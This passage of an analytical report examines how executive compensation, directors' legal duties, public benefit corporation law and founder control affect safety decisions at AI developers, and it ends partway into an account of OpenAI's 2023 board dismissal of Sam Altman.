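A small invented example shows the mechanism. A leader divides her attention between products, which get a share t, and safety, which gets 1 − t. She cares about both, and her satisfaction is ln t + ln(1 − t). The logarithms mean that she dislikes neglecting either one. The company then adds a reward of b times t, because it can measure product revenue but not safety. She is best off where 1/t − 1/(1 − t) + b = 0:

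- With no reward, she divides her attention equally.
- With b = 1.5, safety gets a third.
- With b = 3.75, safety gets a fifth.

Her opinion of safety is the same in all three cases. So a company can hire someone who sincerely worries about AI, and an ordinary pay package can lead her to do less safety work than she would have done unprompted.

Wells Fargo, an American bank, is the best-known real case. It set branch staff targets for the number of accounts per customer, which was easy to count, but did not measure honesty, and staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. At an AI developer, the date of a release and the revenue from it are easy to measure, while the number of disasters avoided is not.

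### A release that pays the owners and harms the public

Even perfect measurement would not remove the conflict between shareholders and the public. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model. The release has a 99% chance of adding 20% to the company's value and a 1% chance of destroying the company and doing $50 trillion of harm to people outside it.

| Who | If it goes well (99%) | If it goes badly (1%) | On average |
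| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners | Gain $200 billion | Lose $1 trillion | Gain $188 billion |
| People outside | No change | Lose $50 trillion | Lose $500 billion |
| Both together | Gain $200 billion | Lose $51 trillion | Lose $312 billion |

A leader who owns 1.3% of this company gains about $2.4 billion on average by releasing the model. If the board gives her more shares, she gains more from the release, so aligning her interests more closely with the owners' makes the decision worse. The example leaves out what customers gain from a better model. If they gained more than $312 billion on average beyond what they pay, the release would be worth its risk, but the owners would approve it either way.

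The kind of pay also affects how much risk a leader will accept. With the same gain and the same possible loss, it is possible to work out the chance of disaster above which different people would refuse, if they thought only of money:

| Whose money counts | Refuses above this chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone's, including people outside | 0.4% |
| A leader with $20 billion in the company and $300 million elsewhere | 4% |
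| Shareholders who own many other companies | 17% |
| A leader paid only in new options | Never |

The leader in the second row values every doubling of her wealth equally, so losing almost everything hurts her more than a 20% gain pleases her. Shareholders with many investments mind such a loss less, because this company is a small part of what they own. A founder whose wealth is all in the company may therefore be more careful than her shareholders would like, though she still accepts about ten times the risk that would be best for everybody. Anthropic forbids its executives to hedge their shares (buy protection against a fall in their value), which keeps them more exposed to a loss and probably makes them a little more cautious.

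Boards use options partly to cancel this caution. An option to buy at today's price gains value when the price rises and expires worthless when it falls, however far it falls. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to add 20% to a company's value or take away 30%. Shareholders lose 5% on average, but the option holder gains an average of 10% of the value of the shares she can buy. New options at the market price would work like this, but Amodei's existing options no longer do, because with the shares at $83, an option to buy at $2.38 loses money almost exactly as a share does.

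The evidence on real executives is mixed. Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, studied jumps in option pay caused by fixed multi-year grant schedules and found that more options led CEOs to take more risk. Rachel Hayes, Michael Lemmon and Mingming Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, studied companies that cut option pay after a change in accounting rules and found little sign that they became more careful.

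All-or-nothing "moonshot" awards like Musk's have the same feature in a stronger form. When the share price is just below a target, a small rise earns the executive a very large payout, while a fall loses him little of the award. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, copied Musk's earlier Tesla plan on a smaller scale, and its chief executive met all twelve targets in half the ten years allowed. *More CEOs want Elon Musk–style 'moonshot' pay packages* (Gerut, 2025) reports that dozens of other such plans are "dead in the water", in the words of Todd Sirras of Semler Brossy, a consulting firm that now advises Anthropic on executive pay.

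Money isn't a leader's only motive. If a disaster would kill her too, she has a reason to avoid it that no contract could strengthen much. Her interests probably differ most from the public's when she would survive the disaster, such as when a model helps criminals shut down hospitals in another country.

### Bonuses for safety

The most direct way to reward caution is to pay executives for safety. Oil and mining companies have done this for decades, usually with a bonus for low injury rates, but such bonuses can pay out even in a year with a major disaster. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean, killed eleven people and caused an enormous oil spill. Transocean still called 2010 its best year ever for safety in that year's proxy statement, judging by the rate and severity of injuries, and its executives received safety bonuses.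 After an outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

Injury rates count frequent small accidents, so a company can lower them by enforcing the use of handrails and hard hats without reducing the risk of a rig explosion. Similarly, if an AI developer paid executives to reduce the number of harmful answers per million conversations, that number might fall while the risk of losing control of its models grew.

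Microsoft has tried a version based on judgement. After a US government review board criticized its security in 2024, the company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked for a smaller cash bonus that year, and the board roughly halved it to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it was in shares. Managers may well have taken the new bonus as a sign that security mattered, but it was a small part of their pay. The serious attack on Microsoft's SharePoint software in July 2025 doesn't prove that the bonus failed, since nobody knows how many other attacks it helped to prevent.

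An even bigger problem for founders is that bonuses are small relative to their shareholdings. A safety bonus equal to Amodei's $1.38 million salary would be worth as much to him as a rise of about half a cent in Anthropic's share price. Bonuses could have more influence on hired managers and less senior staff, whose pay is large relative to what they own.

In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School criticize tying executives' pay to environmental or social goals. They found that about half of the large companies in the S&P 100 index tied some of the chief executive's pay to such goals. The goals usually covered a narrow part of what mattered to employees, communities or the environment, so they could draw attention away from the rest. In most cases, outsiders also couldn't check whether the executive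 had earned the money. A board can therefore set easy goals to pay an executive more while appearing to reward responsibility.

Boards sometimes soften targets, even ones that anyone can check. Gerut describes how the payments company Corpay first required its share price to stay above $350 for ten days in a row, then cut that to three days. Its chief executive met the new condition soon afterwards. A safety target that only insiders understand would be even easier to relax, which is a good reason to let an outside evaluator decide whether the company has met it.

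Companies that include AI in executive pay mostly reward using more of it. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* covers about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026. Only 58 companies, or 2%, included AI in executive incentives, and most of these rewarded adoption and building skills. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social goal in its bonus plan with a target for AI use. A few companies reward managing AI's risks, for example by writing rules for its use. The amounts are usually modest. According to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, strategic and individual goals typically determine 20% to 30% of a bonus, and AI is only part of that.

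Salesforce, which sells business software, goes further by basing half of one share award on recurring revenue from its AI and data products and half on "Agentic Work Units", which count the tasks its AI agents carry out. A count of tasks is the sort of measure Holmström and Milgrom warned about, because it rises whether the agents do the tasks well or badly.

The published terms of the biggest awards at frontier developers reward things other than safety. The Amodeis' stock units depended on time and the listing, Musk's Tesla award depends on market value and operating targets, and the performance part of Pichai's 2022 award depended on Alphabet's share price. Microsoft's security bonus comes closest to pay for safety, but it concerns hacking more than the dangers of a model itself. Boards can privately consider safety when they set the size of a new award, and companies rarely publish the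 bonus terms of ordinary managers and researchers. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that a frontier developer rewards safety somewhere in its pay system, though a developer that did so would have good reason to publish the terms.

### Deferral, clawback and debt-like pay

If harm takes years to appear, a company can make its leaders wait for their money (deferral) or make them return it afterwards (clawback). Banks adopted both after the 2008 financial crisis. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion, before both banks collapsed. Britain later made its most senior bankers wait up to seven years for parts of their bonuses, which their employers could reclaim for up to ten years.

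Making leaders wait to sell their shares helps only if the share price reflects the harm by the time the wait ends. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives had interests closer to the shareholders' did no better in the crisis and may have done worse. Those executives lost a great deal of money on shares they had kept. They had apparently believed in the risks they took, and a longer wait wouldn't have changed their minds. A wait could still discourage a leader who privately expects trouble and plans to sell before it comes.

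Competition can weaken such rules too. British regulators shortened the wait to four years in 2025, partly because they worried that banks in London were losing people to New York. A single AI developer that locked up its engineers' shares for seven years would have the same trouble keeping them from leaving for rivals.

Anthropic has a clawback policy, but it covers pay following a financial restatement, which is a correction of published accounts. American stock exchanges require nearly every listed company to have such a policy. A safety clawback could apply when a leader hid a failed test or broke the company's own safety policy. Wells Fargo's board took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, over bank accounts opened without customers' permission, even though there was no accounting error. But a clawback would be far too small for a disaster on the scale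 of the worked example. A leader who gains $2.4 billion on average from the release would need to lose an extra $244 billion in the 1% case to cancel that gain, and her shares would already be worthless.

Some economists would instead pay executives partly in claims that behave like debt, such as a fixed pension that the company pays only if it survives. An executive gains nothing from such a claim if the company grows by 20% and loses all of it if the company fails, so on its own the claim gives her a reason to avoid any risk. Investors seem to believe that this incentive matters. Chenyang Wei and David Yermack found in *Investor Reactions to CEOs' Inside Debt Incentives* (2011) that when American companies first had to disclose these claims in 2007, bond prices rose and share prices fell at companies whose chief executives held a lot of them.

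An AI leader's debt-like pay would have to be worth many times her shares to make her refuse a risky release. In the worked example, each dollar in shares gains 18.8 cents on average and each dollar of debt-like pay loses one cent, so she turns down the release only if her debt-like pay is worth more than 18.8 times her shares. For her to refuse at the same 0.4% chance of disaster as the public would, it must be worth 50 times her shares, because the harm outside the company is 50 times the company's value. Nobody could add that much to Amodei's $20 billion in shares, so the company would have to take most of them away. Debt-like pay also would not deter a leader if the disaster is human extinction, for the reason thezvi gave about Anthropic's bonds.

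### Cash for risk evaluators, and leaders without shares

It is easier to change the pay of the people who judge whether a model is safe. Like their colleagues, they commonly get much of their pay in shares, so an employee who reports a serious danger may reduce her wealth. A company could pay these evaluators in cash instead. If 100 of them each exchanged $600,000 of shares a year for the same amount in cash, the cash would cost the company $60 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

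Holding shares could make an evaluator's warning more convincing, because the evaluator stands to lose by giving it. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who shares their fortunes than to an outsider on a salary. But test results should persuade people without this proof of the evaluator's sincerity, and the bigger danger is that an evaluator with $10 million in shares will stop short of an alarming conclusion.

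Examples from other industries support the case for cash pay. American rules forbid auditors to own shares in the companies they audit. The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things together, the results can't be attributed to pay alone. They suggest that a developer should combine cash pay with outside checks, and let someone else choose who carries out those checks.

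Anthropic's outside directors, some of whom sit on its safety and risk committee, will receive $100,000 a year in cash plus committee fees, and $325,000 in stock units. Most of their pay is in shares, although a 1% fall in the share price would reduce the value of a year's award by only about $3,250. Directors are supposed to be able to say no to a release, so it would be better to pay them in cash instead of shares, which would cost the company no more.

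The most radical proposal is that leaders should own no shares. In the worked example, a chief executive on a flat salary gains nothing from the release and has a 1% chance of losing her job, so her pay gives her a slight reason to refuse. Under Holmström and Milgrom's theory, a flat salary is also better when the unmeasured task is important enough. The drawback, which bothered Jensen and Murphy, is that she has little reason to avoid waste and may spend the owners' money on growth because running a bigger company is more fun.

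Altman's case is the closest there is to a test of whether a chief executive's shareholding affects how fast a company moves. If the reports about his stake are right, he has led one of the fastest developers in the industry for years on a modest salary, while Brockman and other colleagues became billionaires. He signed enormous computing commitments and plans a listing, though he also held back a model on safety grounds in September. A single case can't show what he would have done with $30 billion in shares, and his outside investments make it harder to interpret. But it counts against the idea that removing the chief executive's shares would by itself slow a company down, at least while rivals, investors and the rest of the staff all create pressure for speed.

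A single developer would also find it hard to stop offering shares to its staff. Corporate Board Member cites Meta's moonshot awards to AI specialists as an extreme example of what companies now pay such people. A developer that stopped offering shares would have to match those sums in cash or lose its best researchers to a company that still offered shares.

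## Directors' duties and founder control: what company law requires and permits

A board that holds back a model for six more weeks of safety tests is very unlikely to lose a lawsuit over it. The law does not require directors to earn shareholders as much as possible as soon as possible, though many people believe it does. If it did, a cautious chief executive would have a good excuse for hurrying.

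An American company can register in any state, wherever its offices are, and that state's law governs its directors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet all chose Delaware, as most large companies do. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

### Care, loyalty and the benefit of the doubt

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two main fiduciary duties, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, for example by reading the test results before a launch and asking how reliable they are. A director who approves the launch without reading anything breaches this duty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company instead of for themselves. A director who approves a launch because she secretly owns a supplier breaches it.

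Delaware lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, and large companies usually have such a clause, but no clause can excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Shareholders seeking damages from directors of those companies therefore have to show more than carelessness.

Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. For example, in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the team's president refused to install lights and play profitable night games. The president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the neighborhood. An Illinois court dismissed the suit, noting that a declining neighborhood might hurt the team too. A board that delays an AI model can give much better reasons, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers,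 and it doesn't have to prove that the delay will be profitable.

The rule gives the same protection to directors who decide to move quickly. If they read a worrying test report, discuss it properly and release the model anyway, a court will probably defer to their decision. They lose this protection if they knowingly let the company break the law, however profitable that is.

### What is true in the belief about profit

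Delaware law does not require directors to maximise short-term returns to shareholders. In 1989 the state's Supreme Court let the directors of the publisher Time pursue their planned merger with Warner, although a rival bidder was offering Time's shareholders a large, immediate cash premium. The court held that directors may choose the time frame in which a company pursues its goals.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so also benefits shareholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) quotes courts as saying that these other groups count "only instrumentally". The founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist wanted to keep it a community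 service and adopted a plan to protect it from eBay, a minority shareholder. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down the plan because directors of a for-profit company couldn't defend a policy meant to keep the company from maximizing its value for shareholders.

So an ordinary board has to be careful about the reasons it gives. It can delay a model to avoid lawsuits, protect its reputation or prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. Its legal position would be weak if its minutes recorded that the delay would make shareholders poorer even in the long run and that the board was doing it for humanity. The board could still refuse a release that would profit the owners but harm the public, as in the earlier example, because no judge would recalculate its estimate of the odds. But it would have to justify the refusal by citing the danger to the company.

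A board has less freedom when it sells control of an ordinary company. Under the Revlon doctrine, from a 1986 case, it must seek the best price reasonably available. A developer that ran out of money and put itself up for sale might have to accept the highest bid, even if the directors trusted a lower bidder more with its models.

The mistaken part of the belief can do harm by itself, because a director who wrongly thinks the law forbids her to vote for a delay won't vote for one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that boards choose profit partly because they think the law obliges them to.

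### The duty to watch for disaster

Directors can also breach their duty by failing to oversee the company. Lawyers call such cases Caremark claims, after a 1996 decision. Shareholders must show either that the board made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or that it had one and consciously ignored the warnings.

The leading case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), was brought by a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 three people died after eating the company's products, which were contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. *Marchand* sets out the shareholder's allegations. Inspectors had found dripping pipes and dirty equipment since 2009, and Blue Bell got ten positive listeria tests in 2014 alone. Managers knew, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers had to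 report on it. The board's 2014 minutes mention sanitation once, when a manager told the directors that an audit had gone well. The directors first discussed listeria two days after the recalls began.

A lower court dismissed the suit, reasoning that Blue Bell had some safety controls and the shareholder was really complaining that they hadn't worked. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision. As Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains, following food regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety, and it was not enough to let managers decide what the board would hear. A board that makes no effort to monitor a "mission critical" risk acts in bad faith, which counts as disloyalty, so the usual charter clause doesn't protect it.

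In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and heard about safety mainly when managers chose to raise it. The judge also found it plausible that the directors had ignored the first crash as a warning. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

An AI developer, like Blue Bell, depends on one kind of product with an obvious danger. Its directors would be wise to demand regular reports, which managers can't withhold, on dangerous capabilities. But if they get the reports, take them seriously and decide to go ahead, they have probably met their oversight duty.

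Directors seldom lose lawsuits over failed oversight, even when they have been badly negligent. Lockwood (2019), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation*, calls such claims difficult to plead and prove, and JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Allows Caremark* describes the Blue Bell suit as a rare success at the pleading stage. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder normally has to show first that at least half of the board couldn't decide impartially whether to sue. At Blue Bell this depended on one director, who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after the director.

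According to DLA Piper (2025), the first Caremark claim to reach trial did so in July 2025. Shareholders accused Meta's directors of letting the company violate users' privacy for years. The suit began in April 2018, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*. The shareholders originally sought at least $7 billion but settled for $190 million after one day of testimony. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay the settlement, which is less than 3% of the original demand. Meta also had to strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*.

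Directors of AI developers may be even less exposed to oversight claims than other directors. Courts developed the oversight duty in cases where companies had broken the law, and have hesitated to extend it to bad business risks. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors, who had missed the danger in subprime mortgages. An AI company could likewise lose control of a model without having broken any law beforehand. Laws that require developers to follow their own published safety policies are therefore more useful than they look, because ignoring the policy becomes a legal violation that directors have to watch for. California passed such a law in 2025.

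### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their boards to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and the company's public purpose. Directors can therefore say openly that a delay will cost shareholders money but is worth it for everyone else.

The first ruling on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors came on 29 July 2026, in the *Drakes Landing* case. MPower, a lender to international students, was running out of cash, and two of its existing lenders offered a rescue. In return, they could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, which would raise their holding from about 25% to 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had approved the deal, saying it hadn't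 looked hard enough for a better one. The judge held that the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price doesn't apply to a public benefit corporation, whose directors, in Wachtell Lipton's (2026) summary, "can and must" balance other interests as well. An AI developer with this legal form could therefore accept a lower bid from a more careful buyer.

The shareholders lost because they complained only about the price. Cooley explains that to get further, they would have had to allege that the committee hadn't informed itself about all three interests, including the students and the mission. Even then, the statute protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That is a very low standard, and it would protect directors who listened to a presentation on safety, gave it little weight and released the model, as well as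 directors who sacrificed the mission to raise money.

Few people can sue to enforce the balance. Shareholders who sue must together hold 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% was worth about $30 billion, so its listing cut the required holding to $2 million, or roughly 24,000 shares. OpenAI is unlisted, and at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion plaintiffs would need $25 billion of its shares. Greg Brockman, its president, might qualify alone, but a pension fund with $1 billion invested would have to join with other shareholders. People harmed by a model can't use this law, because the directors owe them no duty under it.

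The statute lists no remedies. In principle a court could block a transaction, order the directors to decide again or declare that they had failed to balance the competing interests, but *Drakes Landing* ended in dismissal and gives no guidance on these remedies. Damages are unlikely. Without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the usual charter clause protects directors from damages. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the judge thought such a clause would have protected MPower's directors too.

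A company can adopt stricter duties in its charter, for example by providing that a failure to balance counts as disloyalty. By default, the board must report on the public benefit only every two years, only to shareholders, and by standards it chooses, but the charter can require a public report and an outside certifier. It is fair to ask a developer that boasts of its legal form which of these options it has adopted.

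A company can also give up its benefit corporation status, and since 2020 Delaware has not required a supermajority shareholder vote to do so. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and gave up the status in May 2024, CNBC later reported.

Some scholars consider this corporate form nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects directors of ordinary companies who consider other people's interests. That seems right for a short delay. The form matters more when a company is being sold, and it lets directors say openly that a decision will never make money.

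### Founders whom nobody can dismiss

Directors' duties also depend on someone being able to replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The board formally has the power to dismiss him as chief executive, but he can replace the board. Musk's extra votes put him in the same position at SpaceX.

Alphabet is different because its founders no longer run it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes, but neither has a majority alone. The board can dismiss Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and would presumably do so if both founders wanted it to. That makes him easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk.

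Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Google, as the controlling owner, ended the talks that year and merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it depended on Google's money and had already been sold.

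Recent changes have made it harder for other shareholders to challenge a controlling founder:

- **Delaware.** A 2025 law makes it easier for companies to protect deals with a controlling shareholder from lawsuits, and the state's Supreme Court has upheld it. The law also limits which internal documents shareholders can inspect. The Blue Bell case relied heavily on board minutes.
- **Texas.** Since 2025 a listed company has been able to require a holding of up to 3% from anyone who sues on its behalf. At a company worth $2.1 trillion, as SpaceX was after its first day of trading, that would be $63 billion.
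- **Shareholder proposals.** In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, said it would stop judging disputes over whether a company may leave a proposal off the ballot.

*Shareholders Warned Meta’s Board About Child Safety Seven Years Ago* (2026) is the source for the change to shareholder proposals. Its publisher, As You Sow, files such proposals and opposes the change.

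A founder with this much control could delay models for a long time if they cared as much about safety as Zuckerberg did about virtual reality, a project he pursued despite investors' displeasure. Meta's virtual-reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022, when the company's share price fell by 64%. He cut thousands of jobs elsewhere in the company, but the division lost $16.1 billion the next year.

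But control also lets a founder ignore good advice. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and misled the public about their safety. Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media case* (2026) puts the maximum payment at $16.68 billion, while Hong's *Meta’s $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (2026) puts it at $17.1 billion over ten years. California Courts' *Meta Endorses $17B Deal to End Child Safety Suit Against Instagram, Facebook* (2026) reports that the deal came a week into a federal trial. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed, among other things, to limit teenagers to two hours a day and block their access overnight.

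As You Sow says it and its allies had been warning Meta's board since 2019. In 2022 they asked for a report on Meta's failure to control harmful content, and 63.1% of the independent shareholders' votes were in favor. Official support was 19%, which implies that independent shareholders cast only about 30% of the votes.

As You Sow has an interest in telling the story this way. The 2022 proposal was more about hate speech, disinformation and incitement than about children, and a report might have changed nothing. Still, most of the investors who had no part in running Meta wanted the company to examine the harm its platforms were doing, and one man could refuse. If the settlement costs the full $17.1 billion, he bears about $2.2 billion of it through his 13% of the shares, and the other shareholders bear $14.9 billion. Meta can easily afford the full amount, which is about an eighth of its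 planned 2026 spending on data centers and other capital projects. The shares fell 0.4% in early trading, and some analysts thought investors were relieved.

Ignoring a warning about AI could cause harm that no settlement can repair. The safety of founder control depends almost entirely on the founder, who can change their mind, sell their shares or die.

### Does profit wear these structures down?

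Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time. In their theory, this happens even when shareholders care about harm. Suppose you own 100 shares in a clean company, and a bidder who plans to make it dirty offers $10 a share more than the market price. You would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm. But if your decision has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the outcome, refusing is worth 50 cents to you and selling gains you $1,000. You sell, and the other shareholders do the same for the same reason. Managers who foresee this make the company dirty themselves to keep their jobs.

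This can't happen at a company whose founders or nonprofit can refuse any takeover. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore argues that the pressure comes from employees and suppliers who are paid partly in shares, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any investor does, and they have more power to press for it because a developer can't operate without its engineers or its computing power. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards against shareholders, who were never the main threat, but gave large stakes to employees and suppliers who could stop the company from operating.

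The chapter's main evidence is the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft. They certainly had money at stake, since a few months later employees sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. But they may also have liked Altman or resented a dismissal that nobody had explained, and the chapter acknowledges that its account is partly speculation.

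Events since then don't fit a steady drift toward profit. OpenAI held back a model on safety grounds in September 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run eleven days after its listing, when its founders, staff and suppliers all held valuable shares. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that both companies gave up little by delaying. But the theory also has trouble distinguishing the desire for profit from rivalry, since engineers on a flat salary might still badly want to beat the other laboratory.

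The chapter predicts that the existing safeguards will keep failing, although some research it cites gives more reason for hope. Companies owned by foundations, which are common in parts of Europe, tend to be profitable, and the foundations can help them stay committed to a mission. These companies seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers. Nonprofit control of a business can evidently last, though few of these companies had to raise tens of billions of dollars a year from outsiders.

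One of the chapter's remedies is debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Employees who pushed them to abandon it would then own a smaller part of the company. Somebody would have to decide when the founders had abandoned the mission, and lenders would have to accept a low return in the meantime. According to the chapter, there are probably too few such lenders, and a society that takes the danger seriously shouldn't leave it to private arrangements.

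### A safety committee, or a better process

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that state law require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee. Its three members would be independent directors with expertise in AI safety, who would arrange regular audits and hold managers to a compliance plan. Listed companies already need a similar committee for their accounts. The proposal would prevent a repeat of Blue Bell, where safety concerns never reached the board, and would give shareholders a clear standard to sue over.

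The proposal also has some weaknesses. The committee would recommend a safety plan to the full board, which could outvote it over a release. Whoever controls the company would also choose the committee's members, so at SpaceX Musk could remove them. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capitalists' trade association could publish a list of candidates, but this would give investors a part in choosing the people who are supposed to resist them. A company that disliked the rule could reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did in 2024 for other reasons. A federal rule would be harder to escape, and it should cover established companies such as Google and Meta as well as start-ups.

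Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, is more interested in how a company makes decisions than in its legal form. In a commentary for Fortune after Musk lost his case against Altman in May 2026, he objected that both men had presented themselves as the right person to keep AI safe, and wrote that "good intentions are not a governance structure." He wants developers to set safety policies through a documented process with expert advice and stated reasons, make named senior officers responsible for carrying them out, and report audits to an independent board committee. Courts would then check whether the company had followed a serious process, but would not decide whether a model was safe enough.

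Judges could probably do this, since they already examine how boards handle a sale. A company could still reach a reckless decision through a careful process, but it would have to write down its reasons, which would make them harder to disown after an accident. The commentary does not specify who could bring such a case. If only shareholders could, the people most at risk would still have no say. Founder control would also weaken the process, because at Meta one man could approve the safety policy, appoint the officers who carry it out and elect the directors who check their work.

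## OpenAI: nonprofit control and the dismissal of 2023

OpenAI's founders put a charity in charge of the company so that investors could never force it to put profit first. In November 2023 the charity's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

### A charity above a company

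OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and offered investors a limited share of the profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit above that limit would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million, for example, could receive up to $1 billion.

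The nonprofit's board also governed the company. Its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors, and only a minority of them could hold a financial stake. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote. OpenAI warned investors in the company's operating agreement that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

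The founders hoped to raise billions this way and still be free to do things that shareholders would normally punish, such as holding back a profitable model for years. OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that came close to AGI first. The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology didn't cover.

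The limit on profits did little to weaken the incentive to grow, though, because early investors gained from any growth until their stakes had multiplied a hundredfold. Employees also held stakes, which they could sometimes sell to outsiders.

### Five days in November

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The others were Adam D'Angelo (who runs the website Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (who studies AI policy at Georgetown University). Three directors had left earlier that year and the board hadn't replaced them, so four votes made a majority.

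- Friday, 17 November. Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news only shortly before the public did. The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening.
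- Saturday. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told the staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial or safety practices. Investors pressed for Altman's return.
- Sunday. Altman went back to the office for talks, which failed. Murati had sided with him, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.
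- Monday. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever signed it too, and said that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Tuesday. Late in the evening the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, took over as chair, with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other directors. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside review.

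Over the weekend the directors also reportedly asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge Anthropic with OpenAI. He declined.

### What defeated the board

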